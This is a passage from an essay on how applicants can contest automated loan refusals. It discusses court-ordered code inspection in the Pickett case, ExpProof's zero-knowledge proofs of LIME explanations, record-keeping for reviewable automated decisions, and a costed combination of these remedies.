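*Pickett* was unusual, because eighteen other courts had refused to order an independent evaluation of TrueAllele's code. Even in New Jersey, a defendant has to show a particular need for one. Judges assess that need by considering the expert evidence, how specific the request is and how well the court can protect the company's secrets.

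The ruling is still the most direct judicial rejection of the idea that a certificate can replace inspection. The court held that a validation study, which is a kind of attestation, was no substitute for an examination by someone working for the defendant. A cryptographic proof would not have been enough either, because it could show that TrueAllele had run as written but not that Cybergenetics had written it correctly.

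Few refused borrowers could pay for an expert like Pickett's, and a court would be less willing to order disclosure over a small loan than in a murder trial. Under a similar order, an ombudsman or a consumer organisation could examine the model once on behalf of everyone refused a loan on the basis of its output.

### Proving that an explanation is genuine

Inspection is unnecessary if the only worry is that the lender may be lying about how its model reached a decision. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, consider a bank that refuses people with one model and explains the refusals with another, more respectable one. A bank could also adjust the settings of its explanation method until a discriminatory decision looked harmless. Their system prevents both, using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. It produces explanations with LIME, the method that tries a model on slightly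 altered versions of a case:

1. The bank commits to its model before it receives any applications. It also fixes LIME's settings, either publicly or by committing to them.
2. The customer sends her data and a random number. The bank combines her number with one of its own, to which it has already committed, and the result determines which altered cases LIME will use. Neither side can choose convenient ones.
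3. The bank runs the model on her data and on the altered cases, fits LIME's linear formula to the results, and sends her the decision and the factors with the largest weights.
4. It adds a proof that the committed model produced both the decision and the results behind the explanation, and that it computed the explanation correctly. The customer's computer checks the proof.

Proving that the formula was fitted properly takes the most ingenuity. LIME looks for the weights with the lowest penalty, a score that rises with the formula's errors and with the size of its weights. Repeating that search inside a proof would be very slow, so the bank proves only that its result is close to the best possible one. For this type of problem, a second calculation gives a lower limit on any formula's penalty. If the bank's formula has a penalty of 10.00 and the limit is 9.99, its penalty is within 0.01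 of the lowest possible, however the bank found the formula.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets, two on credit and one on income. They used neural networks with two layers of 16 units each, and random forests of five or six decision trees. Each explanation used 300 altered cases and listed five factors. For the neural networks, the server needed at most 1.5 minutes to make a proof. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes.

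They also tried a variant called BorderLIME. If a refusal is clear-cut, all the similar cases may be refusals too, which leaves LIME with nothing to explain. BorderLIME first looks for a nearby case that the model would decide differently and then explains the model's behaviour around that case. This takes longer to prove, as the averages for the neural networks show:

| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
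|---|---|---|
| Time to make the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 kilobytes | 18.3 kilobytes |

Explanations for 10,000 refusals, at 1.5 minutes each, would occupy the server for a little over ten days, which a lender could manage. But these networks have only several hundred parameters. The lender also has to prove what the model returned for all 300 altered cases, so the time needed could rise steeply with a larger model.

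### What a genuine LIME explanation leaves out

Like any other, a proved LIME explanation that looks wrong to the applicant shows at most that the model's estimate is off for somebody with similar data, as Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrated.

Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless explanations. The bank could then run LIME honestly on that model and produce a valid proof. Catching this would require the bank to prove how it trained the model as well.

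The five factors may also omit recent missed payments. The loan applicant would then have a genuine explanation but no reason to suspect a mistake.

But *ExpProof* could still help her. It assumes that the customer supplies the data, which she needs to check the proof. If a lender took most of the data from a credit bureau instead, it would have to show them to her, and she would find the missed payments there before reading the LIME explanation.

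### Records of the whole process

Many mistakes begin outside the model, in the data that an organisation collects or the way its staff use the results. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that explanations of the model give too little information about these mistakes. Its alternative comes from English administrative law, where judges reviewing an official's decision mostly ask whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored what was irrelevant and got the facts right, rather than whether the outcome was right. The paper calls for public and private organisations to keep records that would let someone ask the same questions about an automated decision.

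The records first cover why the organisation wanted the system and what risks it expected, then where the data came from, how developers cleaned it, and how they trained and tested the model. Once the system is in use, the organisation records each decision's inputs and output, what staff did with the result and what happened next. It also records audits and what it has disclosed to outsiders. Cobbe and colleagues stress that the records should describe what people actually did, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure.

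In Idaho, a record of the data cleaning would have shown anyone reviewing the budget formula how much data the state had discarded, even if they had not thought to ask. In the loan example, the records might show that the lender matched accounts to applicants by name without comparing dates of birth. That would explain the mistake and suggest where to look for others.

Keeping every record would be expensive, make the important documents harder to find, and create a large store of personal information that could leak or that the police might seek. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommend choosing records according to who is likely to need them and for what. This is sensible, but the organisation chooses the records, and if it expects a dispute it may deliberately choose badly. Their framework is also a proposal that they did not test on a working system.

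They mention the integrity of the records as a problem that needs more research. Commitments would help, because a lender that had committed to its records at the time could not rewrite them after a complaint, though it could still have left something out.

### A combination for the loan applicant

None of these methods alone gets the applicant her loan, but a lender could combine several of them without publishing its model. It would show the applicant her data, prove its answers to a few "what if" questions, seal a record of the decision and give a reviewer the power to reverse it.

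The lender sends the applicant her file with the refusal, including the name of each creditor and the dates of any missed payments. It also gives her the key to its commitment to that file, so she can check that the model used it. She sees a card she never had. Sending the file costs the lender little, but it compromises the privacy of her namesake, whose missed payments the lender has now shown to a stranger. An identity thief who applied in the applicant's name could get her file the same way, so the lender has to check who is asking.

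She still does not know whether the error made a difference, so she asks whether the lender would have approved her without that card. The lender runs the model on the corrected file, reports the result as "approve", and proves that it came from the same model that refused her. If the result had been "refuse", she would have learned that removing the entries was not enough to get the loan.

This proof covers one run of the model instead of LIME's 300, so it should take much less computation than a proved explanation. The harder part is getting the question right. If the model also uses the credit bureau's score, the false entries have lowered that score too, and the bureau has to recalculate it before the lender can give a correct answer.

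The answers also reveal something about the model. Ten answers of "approve" or "refuse" reveal very little, but if 10,000 refused applicants asked ten questions each, their 100,000 pooled answers might well be enough to reconstruct a simple scorecard. The lender could reduce this risk by accepting only questions about correcting or removing entries in the person's own file. That would suit this applicant, but someone who suspected racial discrimination could no longer ask what would have happened if they were white.

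The sealed record contains the model, the threshold, the file, the decision and the history of how the lender built and used the system. The applicant may never need anyone to open it, but it protects her if the lender denies that the false entries were there. It also lets a regulator trace the cause and look for other people with the same problem. The lender has to store it securely for as long as someone might bring a claim. The record is of little use unless a court or regulator can order the lender to open it.

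In this combination, only the reviewer can change the result. The applicant sends evidence of her date of birth and a letter from the card company confirming she was never its customer. The reviewer removes the card, reruns the model, gets 0.67 and approves the loan. No proof about the original decision could have accounted for this evidence, because the lender did not have it at the time.

Reviewers are probably also the largest running cost. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 people whom the lender refuses each year dispute an entry, and each review takes a trained employee an hour, at $60. The reviews cost $30,000 a year. If the "what if" answers persuade 200 of those people that a correction would not get them the loan, the cost falls to $18,000. If the other 300 reviews reverse 150 refusals, the lender has spent $120 per reversal. It would spend more if applicants could also appeal to someone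 outside the firm, but the possibility of an outside appeal may make its own reviewers more careful, as it seems to do in Medicare Advantage.

The combination does less for the nurse, whose file contains no mistakes. She can show the reviewer her contract for a better-paid job. But if the model is simply bad at assessing people like her, she has no fact to correct, and she cannot learn of the problem from her file or the proofs. An expert would have to examine the model for her, with the kind of access that Pickett's expert received. Her expert could build other models from the same data and might find that seven out of 20 would have approved her. The nurse would not have to see the model herself, and the expert would need little information from her, whereas AF's advocates needed his side of the story.
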